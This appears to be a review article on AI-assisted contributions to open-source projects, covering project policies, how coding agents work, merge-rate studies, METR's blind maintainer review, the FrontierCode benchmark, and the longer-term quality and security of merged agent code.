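# Human-Reviewed LLM Contributions to Open-Source Projects: Code, Documentation and Art

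## What counts as a human-reviewed LLM contribution?

Anyone may read, use, change and share open-source software under the terms of its licence. Most projects of any size also accept changes from outside. A contributor, who often has no authority over the project, proposes a change, and a maintainer, who does, accepts or rejects it and looks after whatever is added. Since the early 2020s, contributors have been able to write part of their changes with a large language model (LLM), a model trained to produce text, including program code, from a prompt, and projects have had to decide what to do with the results.

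Most of the written rules on AI in open-source projects are very new. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, tracked 92 policies with their own file, and 84 of those dated from 2026. They also classified 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of the 281, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 67.3% demand a high level of human involvement, meaning that the contributor must understand, review, test or answer questions about the work. Some projects also exclude generated art altogether, as Blender's developers would under their *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*.

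### From bug report to merged change

In a hypothetical example, a photo viewer crashes when someone opens an empty folder. A user files an issue (a report on the project's public tracker) with the steps that lead to the crash. A contributor makes a separate copy of the project's files to work in and finds that the program tries to get the first picture in the folder without checking that there is one. The contributor adds the check and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version.

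GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages that follow. Automated checks build the program and run its tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare the result with the expected one. A maintainer reads the diff (a line-by-line display of the changes), comments on it, may ask for revisions, and then merges or closes the pull request.

The work continues after the merge, and the contributor may no longer be around to help. A year later, somebody rewriting the folder-loading code may need to know why that check is there. Or the check may turn out to hide pictures on slow network drives, and a maintainer has to repair it or revert it (add a new change that undoes the old one).

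### How an LLM produces a patch or a page

An LLM continues text. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which the model will almost certainly complete with "mat". Given the opening of a function, it continues the code in the same way. It works on tokens, which are pieces of text turned into numbers. A contributor using only a chat model pastes in a crash report, gets back some code and copies it into the project by hand.

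A coding agent combines the model with a program that lets it act. The program lists the available tools, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For the photo viewer, the agent searches for the folder-loading code, writes the check, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that a modern repository (a project's files and their history) often exceeds what a model can read at once, so the agent works from a selection. That selection may omit the file that explains why the code looks odd.

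An agent writes documentation in the same way, by reading source files and existing pages and then describing them. A bad patch may fail a test, but a false sentence in a manual usually produces no error message unless the project runs the manual's code examples.

### Reading, running and changing the output

A contributor can review, test and edit an LLM-generated patch before anyone else sees it. Projects' rules often don't distinguish between these steps, though each establishes something different.

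Reviewing the output means reading it until one can explain what every part does. Reading can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a stray change elsewhere in the file or a function that duplicates one the project already has. But it leaves the reviewer with a belief about what the code does, and generated code makes that belief easy to form. Developers of QGIS, a mapping program, complain of this in the exchange that Sutton (2026) answered in *Floating an idea*. One finds the quality of LLM code hard to judge because training makes the code plausible. Another adds that reviewing in depth has always taken a lot of mental energy.

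The maintainer of the painting program Krita raises a more fundamental objection in *Policy on LLM code?*, arguing that no programmer fully understands the code they work with, and that contributors of LLM code have not even put thought into it, so understanding it on review is not enough. This argument is not based on measurement, and it would also count against much of the code that people copy from elsewhere. Still, it is right that reading code cannot give contributors the reasons behind choices they never made.

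Testing the output means running it. Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, asks contributors to check by hand that the change works, then add an automated test that fails if the change is removed. A test that opens a folder of ten pictures passes with or without the photo viewer's fix, so it is no evidence that the fix works. Testing shows that the code behaves properly only in the cases somebody tried, and it is little help in judging whether the code is readable or suits the project. When one model writes both the patch and the test, a single misreading of the issue can shape both, and the test then passes even though the patch is wrong.

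Editing the output means deleting, renaming or replacing parts of it. In the discussion under the *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, a Blender developer describes how an AI tool drafted support for storing some data as half-size numbers. About 200 lines repeated what the program already did for other data types. Another 20 converted between number formats, and the developer could not easily tell whether they were correct or who held the copyright, so those lines were replaced with an implementation from a source with a known, compatible licence. Editing fixes faults found through reading and testing but reveals few new ones, and the edited patch needs testing again.

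Some editing happens after the pull request is open, where outsiders can see it. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Revisions to the merged pull requests most often fixed bugs (47.7%), followed by documentation updates (29.0%), code restructuring (27.1%) and style changes (23.4%); one revision could do several of these. Outsiders can't tell how much the contributors had already changed before submitting.

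### What the maintainer's review adds

A small Linux kernel patch, written entirely by an LLM, including its description, went through both the contributor's checks and the maintainer's. Corbet (2025), in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, reports a talk by the kernel developer Sasha Levin, who submitted the patch and had reviewed and tested it. It replaced a hand-built lookup table with the kernel's standard kind and went into version 6.15. The kernel takes changes by email, but the stages are much the same.

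When the article appeared, a reader noticed that the patch had also dropped `__read_mostly`, a marker that affects where the data sits in memory. Because the marker is a performance hint, testing the table's results would not have revealed the loss. Levin, who wrote the kernel's standard table code, had missed it. Nobody had decided to remove the marker, though the fault was minor and another reader thought the table might be better off without it.

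The maintainer who accepted the patch, nevets (2025), writes in *ReviewGPT* of having missed the marker's removal too, because Levin seemed to be the author and would not have removed it lightly without mentioning it. This is one anecdote about one line, but it suggests that maintainers do not simply repeat the contributor's check. They rely on assumptions about how the author worked, and they spend attention on other matters, such as whether the project wants the change and who will look after it. The compiler project LLVM requires contributors to read and review LLM output before they ask anyone else to, on the ground that processing contributions takes a great deal of maintainers' time and energy.

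A merge does not prove that a maintainer read the change. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes endorsement, which is clear acceptance of a particular pull request, from accountability, which is responsibility for the code after it is merged. A team can be accountable for code that nobody clearly endorsed, because repositories can be set to merge changes automatically. Among 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools, mostly from mid-2025, people kept almost all the authority to merge. Yet 76.5% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools went from initial development to their outcome with no recorded review stage.

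### A scale of human involvement

Jha and colleagues sort the use of coding tools into six levels, from autocomplete to an agent that starts tasks by itself. They define each level by what the agent may do without permission and what a human must approve. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same agent can be at level 2 when a person approves each set of edits and at level 4 when it works unattended and a person approves only the finished pull request.

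They do not specify which person, and a project needs to know that. If the first human to read the pull request is the maintainer, the contributor's review never took place. Sorted by what the contributor does before submitting, the range looks like this:

| Kind of use | What the LLM or agent does | What the contributor does before submitting |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Suggests the next few words or lines | Accepts or rejects each suggestion while typing |
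| Fragment on request | Writes a function or paragraph from a prompt | Fits it into their own work |
| Reworked draft | Writes most of the change | Reads it, tests it and rewrites parts |
| Checked draft | Writes the whole change | Reads and tests it, and finds nothing to alter |
| Unread draft | Writes the whole change, often the description too | Submits it |
| Agent alone | Writes and submits the change | Nothing |

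For this dispute, human-reviewed output means the reworked draft, the checked draft, and any sizeable fragment that was reworked or checked in the same way. Levin's patch was a checked draft. Completion is rarely controversial. Developers interviewed for *From Requirements to Code* (2025) could judge completions with little effort because the suggestions appeared just where they were about to type. Contributions in the last two rows do not count as human-reviewed, however good the code is.

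"AI-assisted contribution" is a broader term that covers anything an LLM produced a substantial part of, whether or not a person has read it. Projects differ on what counts as substantial. Hora and colleagues note that the game engine Godot presumes a change of under 15 lines is trivial. They also quote the three-step disclosure scale of a project called PicoClaw, whose top step, "fully AI-generated", still involves the contributor reviewing and validating the code. Disclosing how much of a contribution an LLM produced does not show how much of it a person checked.

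People also change how much they review over time. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits to no longer reviewing every line that agents write, even for production software. ("Vibe coding" originally meant accepting generated code with little or no inspection.) Willison has begun to treat an agent's work like a service from another team in a large company, using it first and inspecting it only when something goes wrong, and worries that each success makes misplaced trust more likely.

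This complicates the evidence, because a contributor's reading leaves no trace in the repository. Watanabe and colleagues found their pull requests by searching descriptions for the line "Generated with Claude Code", which shows that an agent took part but not whether anyone read the result. Studies built on such traces measure AI-assisted contributions, an unknown share of which were human-reviewed.

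### Quality, and four separate claims

Quality covers five properties, and a change can have some without the others. The photo viewer's fix is correct if the program no longer crashes on an empty folder and still opens full ones. It is secure if it gives an attacker no new way to attack. It is readable if the next person can see what it does, and it fits the project's design if it handles the empty case the way the rest of the program does. The last property, ease of later change, takes the longest to judge. A working patch can still fail on design. Watanabe and colleagues describe a pull request that a project closed because the code bypassed the project's own mechanism for converting data for storage. For documentation, correctness means that the text matches the software. Under the *AI/LLM tool policy* of PROJ, a library for map projections, the contributor should also check generated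 documentation for relevance.

The common position on LLM contributions amounts to four claims:

1. LLM-written code is acceptable once the contributor has reviewed, tested and, where necessary, edited it.
2. The same goes for documentation.
3. Projects should refuse generated media: images, 3D models, music, speech and sound effects made with generative AI.
4. The contributor's checking keeps the review burden, the time and attention maintainers spend judging, correcting and answering contributions, in proportion to what the contributions are worth.

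Someone can accept some of these and reject others. Krita's maintainer denies the first outright. PROJ requires contributors to review LLM output before submitting it, which serves the fourth, but says its community has not decided whether LLM code is acceptable at all. Good code can still be "extractive", LLVM's word for a contribution that takes maintainers more effort to process than it is worth.

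The third claim mostly concerns different technology. A reader explains in the comments under Corbet's article that image generators typically start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt, whereas an LLM adds one token after another. Audio generators are also usually separate from the LLMs that write code. But an LLM can produce some graphics and sound by writing text. It can write a vector graphic in the SVG format, which is a text file of shapes and coordinates, or a short program that synthesises a beep. The game engine project Bevy, in its *AI Policy*, bars images, 3D models and audio that anyone has "authored or modified" with generative AI tools. This would seem to exclude an LLM-written icon, even though a maintainer can read every line of it in the diff. It is less clear how the policy applies to the beep program, since the contributor submits code.

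## Does generated code meet maintainers' standards?

The case for accepting reviewed LLM code depends partly on how good the code is before review, because the contributor has to find and fix its flaws. Researchers have mostly measured this by counting how often projects merge pull requests from coding agents. This is easy to do across thousands of projects, but whether a patch was merged is a poor measure of its quality. A few groups have instead had maintainers judge patches directly or write down in detail what they would accept.

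### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 Claude Code pull requests from the tool's first two months, late February to the end of April 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of 567 pull requests that the same people had made in the same repositories without Claude Code's signature. The difference is statistically significant, though not large. Matching by author strengthens the study because regular contributors get their work accepted more easily than strangers do, whatever tools they use. Projects took about the same time to merge both kinds, with a median of 1.23 hours for the AI-assisted pull requests they accepted and 1.04 hours for the others.

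Few of the 92 rejected AI-assisted pull requests were turned down for a recorded technical reason. Two had a poor design, one was needlessly complicated and one broke something. Projects chose another solution over eleven, five existed only to trigger the automated checks, and three were too large to review. One contributor withdrew a change because they doubted Claude's output. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that most rejections stem from the project's circumstances rather than flaws in the code. Their data can't really support that, because 59 of the 92 (64.1%) were closed without explanation, and any number of those may have contained bad code.

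Of the AI-assisted pull requests that were merged, 54.9% were merged without revision, compared with 58.5% of the others. The researchers counted a pull request as unrevised if it had a single commit (a saved batch of changes), so this measure misses any rewriting before that commit. When people did revise, they changed similar amounts in both groups. The AI-assisted changes were initially larger, adding a median of 48 lines compared with 24. In a classified sample, 39.9% of them served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the others.

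Much of the other research draws on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) compared five agents on 33,596 of these pull requests. All were made to repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), and the data run to 1 August 2025.

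| Agent | Pull requests | Bug fixes merged | New features merged | Average over task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82% | 81% | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 68% | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 57% | 57% | 66% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 43% | 54% | 55% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 42% | 38% | 45% |

The averages give every type of task equal weight, so small categories with high rates, such as build settings, can raise them. Weighted by the number of pull requests, Claude Code's rate is about 59%, some 25 percentage points below the rate in the earlier study, which covered the same tool and an overlapping period. The two samples differ in ways that would produce this gap. Rahman and colleagues divided merged pull requests by all those submitted, so open ones lowered the rate, while Watanabe and colleagues left open ones out. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 pull requests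 for which they couldn't find enough ordinary ones by the same author, which will have removed many newcomers. They also accepted repositories with as few as ten stars.

Codex's place at the top of the table doesn't necessarily mean its code is the best. Rahman and colleagues also used a classifier to identify commit messages that explain both what changed and why. On average, only 32% of Codex's messages passed, the lowest share of the five, compared with 68% of Claude Code's. Commit messages are a small part of quality, but projects evidently weren't basing their merge decisions on them.

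*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) sampled pull requests meant to make software faster, 1,130 by agents and 1,130 by people, from the same set of repositories up to June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's, so the difference was still there a year later, at least for this kind of work.

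### Why a merge is weak evidence of quality

These studies identify AI use by its traces, so they count a pull request as human-written if the contributor deleted the agent's signature or copied the code from a chat window. Nobody knows whether this makes AI-assisted code look better or worse in the comparison. Careful contributors who thoroughly rework a draft may see no reason to credit the tool, which would remove some of the best work from the AI group. Contributors who expect a hostile reception also have a reason to hide the tool, and their work may be the worst.

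The choice of repositories also matters, because a sample with many small projects will make any agent look better. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes by six agents, drawn from a later version of AIDev that runs to October 2025. Projects in the third of repositories with the fewest stars merged 64% of the fixes they had reached a decision on, compared with 44% in the third with the most stars.

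The bigger problem is that the person who merges a change is often the person who asked the agent for it. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the pull request comes from the account of whoever ran the agent. Qi and colleagues found that this person had also done the merging in 81% of merged pull requests for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from a bot account, and someone else has to merge them. The three agents at the top of the table above are the three whose users can merge their own pull requests. Self-merging can't fully explain the ranking, since Cursor did worse than Copilot in the performance sample (42% against 50%), but it is a large part of what a merge rate measures.

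One such merge took place in wavesurfer.js, a library for drawing sound waves on web pages. Its owner had Codex write a fix to stop the program from recomputing frequency data every time a user zooms. The owner merged the 19-line change after four minutes without comment, so it counts as a success in the merge statistics. But the new code compares the current audio with a saved copy that it never saves, so the program still recomputes the data on every zoom.

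Self-merging also distorts the comparison between agents and people. In five repositories that received many pull requests from both in the first half of 2025, projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests (nearly all Devin's) and 80% of the people's. But people with merge rights often merged their own pull requests without waiting for anyone's approval. If only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the figures are 39% for agents and 35% for people.

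In crewAI, one of the five, the same edit was first closed without being merged and later merged. Devin proposed deleting two lines that it described as duplicating text in the model's prompt. An automated review comment appeared from a maintainer's account, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the deletion within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

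Across the whole sample, acceptance correlated far more strongly with the agent's history in a repository than with anything about the fix itself. Projects that had merged many of the agent's earlier contributions accepted about 70% of its new fixes, while those that had merged few or none accepted about a third. Including a test made no detectable difference (55% were accepted with a change to the tests, 58% without). Measuring quality more directly would require showing patches to maintainers who don't know where they came from.

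### Maintainers judging patches blind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of this question in March 2026. The study started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. A model gets the issue and the old code and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs tests that the model has not seen, some of which fail on the old code and pass on the project's own fix. For years, AI companies have quoted scores on this benchmark as evidence of how well their models program.

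METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing framework pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI-generated patches for 95 of the issues. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each patch appeared as a pull request in a private copy of the project, and METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes, giving a main reason. They had no automated checks to look at, but METR told them that the patches had passed the grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, which favours the AI patches.

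Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the grader. The other 31 had failed it and were included to check whether it was rejecting good patches. Maintainers found a valid patch among these 31 for only one of 27 issues, so METR counted every patch that failed the grader as one a maintainer would also have rejected.

Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so a raw acceptance rate is hard to interpret. METR therefore included in the review 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. Their objections were mostly small, since on average they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable.

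The 68% then serves as the yardstick:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, because they accepted 68% of the human patches that had been good enough to merge. The grader's score needs no adjustment because METR assumes that all the human patches pass the grader.

Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' raw acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. The adjustment narrows the gap to 24.2 points. These figures imply that about 58% of all attempts passed the grader and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

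Dividing by 68% assumes that whatever makes maintainers reject good human patches affects good AI patches in the same proportion, which is reasonable but unproven. The 68% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. That gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published intervals leave out. Using either end of that range would make the gap roughly 16 or 30 points, so the gap is still well above zero, but its exact size is unreliable.

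Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not resolve the issue, resolved it but broke other code, or worked but fell short on code quality, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. The acceptance rate hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing better code, and GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

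When a project requires human review, some of these problems are easier to catch than others. Any careful contributor can find out that a patch doesn't work by trying it on the case in the issue. Breakage elsewhere is harder to spot, though the project's test suite will catch some of it. First-time contributors usually can't tell when a working patch ignores the project's conventions, because they don't know them.

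Each agent had a single attempt with no feedback, and METR changed nothing in the AI patches except to remove leftover debugging files. The human patches were the versions that projects had merged, mostly after some back and forth with a reviewer. The study therefore measures the quality of the unread draft, and METR says explicitly that it doesn't compare programmers with models on equal terms. The 24-point gap is roughly what human review has to close, and the study doesn't show whether contributors can close it.

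The study has other limits. The three projects are mature Python projects with strict habits, and the fixes are small, with the human patches changing about 17 lines on average. The issues were old, so a maintainer may have recognised a patch that the project had merged years before. METR also found that maintainers' acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores, but this result nearly vanishes when the analysis includes only the models that were the best of their time. Above all, the models are old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and several generations have followed.

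### What newer models score on a stricter test

The closest thing to a current answer comes from Cognition, which has a commercial interest in the question. It sells Devin, one of the agents in the table above, and trains its own coding models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that the company released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks, drawing on 36 repositories that they maintain and spending over 40 hours on each task. They spent part of that time looking for flaws in their own grading, for instance by submitting a deliberately lazy solution to see whether it would pass.

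An agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing and style. Its patch is graded on whether it solves the problem without breaking anything else, passes the project's build and style checks, includes meaningful tests and leaves unrelated files alone. An LLM also grades the patch's readability and adherence to the project's conventions, following written instructions. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers because failing them would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

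One task shows how this can catch problems that ordinary tests miss. The agent has to route all the warnings in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's output can detect the problem today. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this incomplete routing a blocker.

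Scores have risen quickly. In June the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version of them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, then made the test harder, with 43% more blockers and reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. On this version Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The other six models in the comparison scored 28.6% or less. The comparison predates the models announced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

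A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the patches clear every blocker, and probably more, because patches that clear them all can still lose points for style. It isn't the share of patches that maintainers would merge. FrontierCode's standard is also stricter than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because the auditors had found an edge case that the original missed. METR's maintainers refused 32% of human patches that projects had already merged, so an ordinary contributor would presumably lose points on FrontierCode too.

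Cognition has a stake in the results, since its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises that the company's own model scored 50.0% on version 1.1 at a much lower price than its rivals. That model scored 23.9% on version 2.0, sixth of eight, so the new version at least does not make Cognition's model look good. But Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't judge whether the criteria are fair. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page republishes the scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent check.

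As in METR's study, the agents work alone and nobody edits the patch before grading. The models have improved a lot since 2025, but strict maintainers would still reject many of their unedited patches, particularly the larger ones.

### What a contributor's test has to show

Agents readily supply tests. FrontierCode runs these tests on the unfixed code and requires them to fail there, the same standard Willison sets for contributors.

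Many tests in real projects would not pass this check. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged performance fixes by agents, each of which had changed at least one test file, and ran the code before and after each fix. In 28 cases the tests ran on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed. Only two of the 30 fixes came with a test that failed on the old code because of its performance. Nine of the fixes brought no significant gain or made the program slower, and three more brought a smaller gain than claimed.

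These numbers may not hold for fixes in general, because the researchers picked fixes they could build and time reliably rather than a random sample. They also re-ran no human fixes, so the result doesn't show that people do better. Peng and colleagues found that even among pull requests reporting some kind of validation, only about half gave any performance figure, and agents and people hardly differed. A speed-up should also leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so a test of behaviour should pass both before and after it. Such a test can help catch breakage, but it can't show that the fix made the program faster.

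In one case from the study, Copilot rewrote a function in the build tool Rsbuild that finds the common parent of a list of file paths, and added a test requiring it to handle 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, and a version 2,000 times slower would still have passed, so the test could not show that the rewrite was faster.

The same mistake is easy to make in the hypothetical photo viewer. Suppose that it decodes a picture again every time the user scrolls past the thumbnail, and that a contributor's fix keeps the decoded thumbnail in memory. An agent might offer this test:

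```python
def test_thumbnail_is_fast():
    viewer = Viewer("ten_pictures")
    start = time.perf_counter()
    viewer.thumbnail(0)
    viewer.thumbnail(0)
    assert time.perf_counter() - start < 2   # seconds
```

It asks for the same thumbnail twice and requires both to arrive within two seconds. If decoding takes 40 milliseconds, the old code needs 80 and passes easily. Lowering the limit to 60 milliseconds would make the test fail on the old code, but it would also fail at random on a slow or busy machine. Counting the work is more reliable than timing it:

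```python
def test_thumbnail_decodes_once():
    viewer = Viewer("ten_pictures")
    with patch.object(viewer, "decode", wraps=viewer.decode) as decode:
        viewer.thumbnail(0)
        viewer.thumbnail(0)
    assert decode.call_count == 1
```

Here `patch.object`, from Python's standard library, lets `decode` work as usual and counts the calls. The old code calls `decode` twice, so the test fails. With the fix, the second request gets the thumbnail from memory, so `decode` is called only once and the test passes.

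Checking this takes a contributor a few minutes. They restore the old version of the program file but keep the new test, run the test and read the error, then put the fix back and run the test again. Reading the error matters because a test can fail for the wrong reason. If the test calls a function that the fix introduced, it will fail on the old code because the function isn't there, and an automated check that only requires a failure will still pass. In the photo viewer, the error should show two calls where the test expected one.

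Even the repaired test shows only that the viewer decodes once. Checking whether scrolling feels any faster requires measurements on a folder of realistic size. In java-util, a Java utility library, an agent replaced a plain search with a binary search. The new code was 9% slower on the four keys in the pull request's test, but 4.8 times faster on 600 keys. Tests also can't determine whether a project wants the change. Copilot opened a pull request adding a cache to the Git client GitButler, with a test much like the repaired one. The maintainer closed it within 90 minutes because the program already had caching elsewhere.

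Fixes can also fail on inputs that nobody tried. Qi and colleagues generated extra tests for the lines changed by each of the 30 fixes and compared the old and new code's output. In 14 cases the fix changed the program's behaviour in a way that its description didn't mention, and in 10 of those the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle. One rate limiter, which should restrict clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another program crashed when someone registered a 32nd component type. A contributor who understands the code would think to check edge cases like these.

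For "human-tested" to mean anything in a project's rules, the contributor should have seen the new test fail on the old code for the reason given in the issue, then pass with the fix. They should also have run the project's existing tests and tried some awkward inputs by hand. This testing is worth requiring, but it replaces only part of the review. The AI patches that passed SWE-bench's grader had already passed tests that fail before a fix and pass after it, yet the maintainers in METR's study would still have sent back roughly half of them.

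## Does AI-assisted code hold up after it is merged?

Some faults in merged code appear only when people use the code or build on it, so several research groups have followed agents' code for months after the merge. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from counting different things.

### What the measures can miss

Line survival, the share of added lines that nobody has changed or deleted after a given time, is an ambiguous measure of code quality. Suppose the photo viewer's project merges the thumbnail cache in January, and by July nobody has changed a line of it. Its line survival would be 100%, perhaps because the code is sound, but perhaps because few users open folders large enough to need it, or because the one maintainer who understood it has left and everyone else avoids the file. A low figure can also mislead, because people rewrite code to add features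 that users asked for as well as to fix bugs.

Even tracing a line of code through a project's history is error-prone. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked several tracing methods against about 300 lines that they traced by hand. One method looks for each line at its original line number, and only 36% of the modifications it reported were real. Most of the others were lines that had just moved, for instance because somebody inserted code above them or renamed the file.

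Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured follow-up changes by counting later commits to each pull request's most-changed file and dividing by the size of the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. Multiplying these rates by the median sizes gives roughly 2.5 follow-up commits per pull request for Claude Code and 2.8 for people, so nearly all of the apparent advantage comes from dividing by pull request size.

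Corrective maintenance, meaning later changes that repair something, is closer to what a project cares about. To measure it, researchers have to infer the reason for each of thousands of commits. One commit message in Rahman and colleagues' data reads "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". The commit only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, but a rule that searches for the word "fix" counts it as a bug fix. The measure also misses bugs that nobody has noticed.

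A revert is a stronger sign that a change went wrong, though people often repair a bad change instead of reverting it. Kraishan searched the later commits to the most-changed file for revert-like messages. This method misses rewrites whose commit messages don't mention a revert, and it apparently also counts reverts of other people's changes to the same busy file.

To check security, researchers use scanners to search code for risky patterns, such as a password written into the program. The scanners don't show whether an attacker could exploit what they find, and a careless pattern can distort the count. An early version of Kraishan's pattern for unsafe file paths matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

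### More repairs in one study, fewer reverts in another

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added between May 2025 and May 2026 to 182 open-source repositories, all of which had used coding agents for at least three months. They identified agents' commits by traces such as signatures, so here too the human group must contain some unmarked AI-written code.

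The study compared the two groups using a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' lines get changed divided by the rate for human lines in the same repository. If 2 in 1,000 human lines change on a given day, a ratio of 1.5 means that 3 in 1,000 agent lines do. For changes of any kind, the ratio was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference. At the end, 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unchanged, but the agents' lines were younger on average and had had less time to change.

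The ratio for repairs was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The difference is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, and a bug fix can also change lines that didn't cause the bug. People made more than half of the bug-fix changes to agents' code. Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a codebase was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher.

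Agents' commits also introduced more security weaknesses than human commits. Per line of source code, the scanner Semgrep reported 1.14 times as many findings in agents' commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind. For a second scanner, which checked the outside packages that commits add for known vulnerabilities, the ratios were 1.10 overall and 1.15 for severe vulnerabilities.

Kraishan's results look more favourable. The study covers the same 33,596 agent pull requests as the merge-rate table above, plus 4,027 by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025, and tracks the merged ones for 90 days. By Kraishan's count, projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes, about half the human rate of 11.5%, and 14.5% of Devin's, about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, statistically no different from the human rate.

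The gap between Codex and Devin is a good reason not to treat all agents' code alike, but it is weaker evidence of how either compares with people. Kraishan chose the human pull requests from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests, but only 9,750 agent pull requests came from those repositories. The revert rates cover 23,248 agent pull requests, so at least 58% of these came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. Projects also revert changes at different rates, and users give different agents different tasks.

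On security, Kraishan found at least one risky pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Most of the difference came from passwords and keys written into the code, and from constructs that run text as code. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, which its long pull requests may partly explain. These results are largely compatible with Xia and Miller's because the two studies measured different things. Kraishan searched for eight classes of weakness in three programming languages and counted affected pull requests; the differences per line were negligible. Xia and Miller used a much broader scanner, counted findings per line and studied mostly later code. Neither study checked whether the weaknesses were exploitable. A project would be unwise to assume that agents' code is safer, since Xia and Miller also found the largest gap among severe findings.

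### How one pull request changes the verdict on Devin

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the method. They tracked the lines added by 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025 and analysed the same code in 88 ways.

Devin is the clearest case. It had 412 pull requests in the data, and one of them, in a PDF library called pdfme, added 36,537 lines. That was 42% of all the lines Devin contributed, and only 4.8% of them had changed by the end of the year. Together, Devin's five largest pull requests held 50.2% of its lines, of which 5.5% had changed. In the other 407, 37.5% of the lines had changed. The overall share is the average of the two, weighted by lines:

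0.502 × 5.5% + 0.498 × 37.5% ≈ 21.4%

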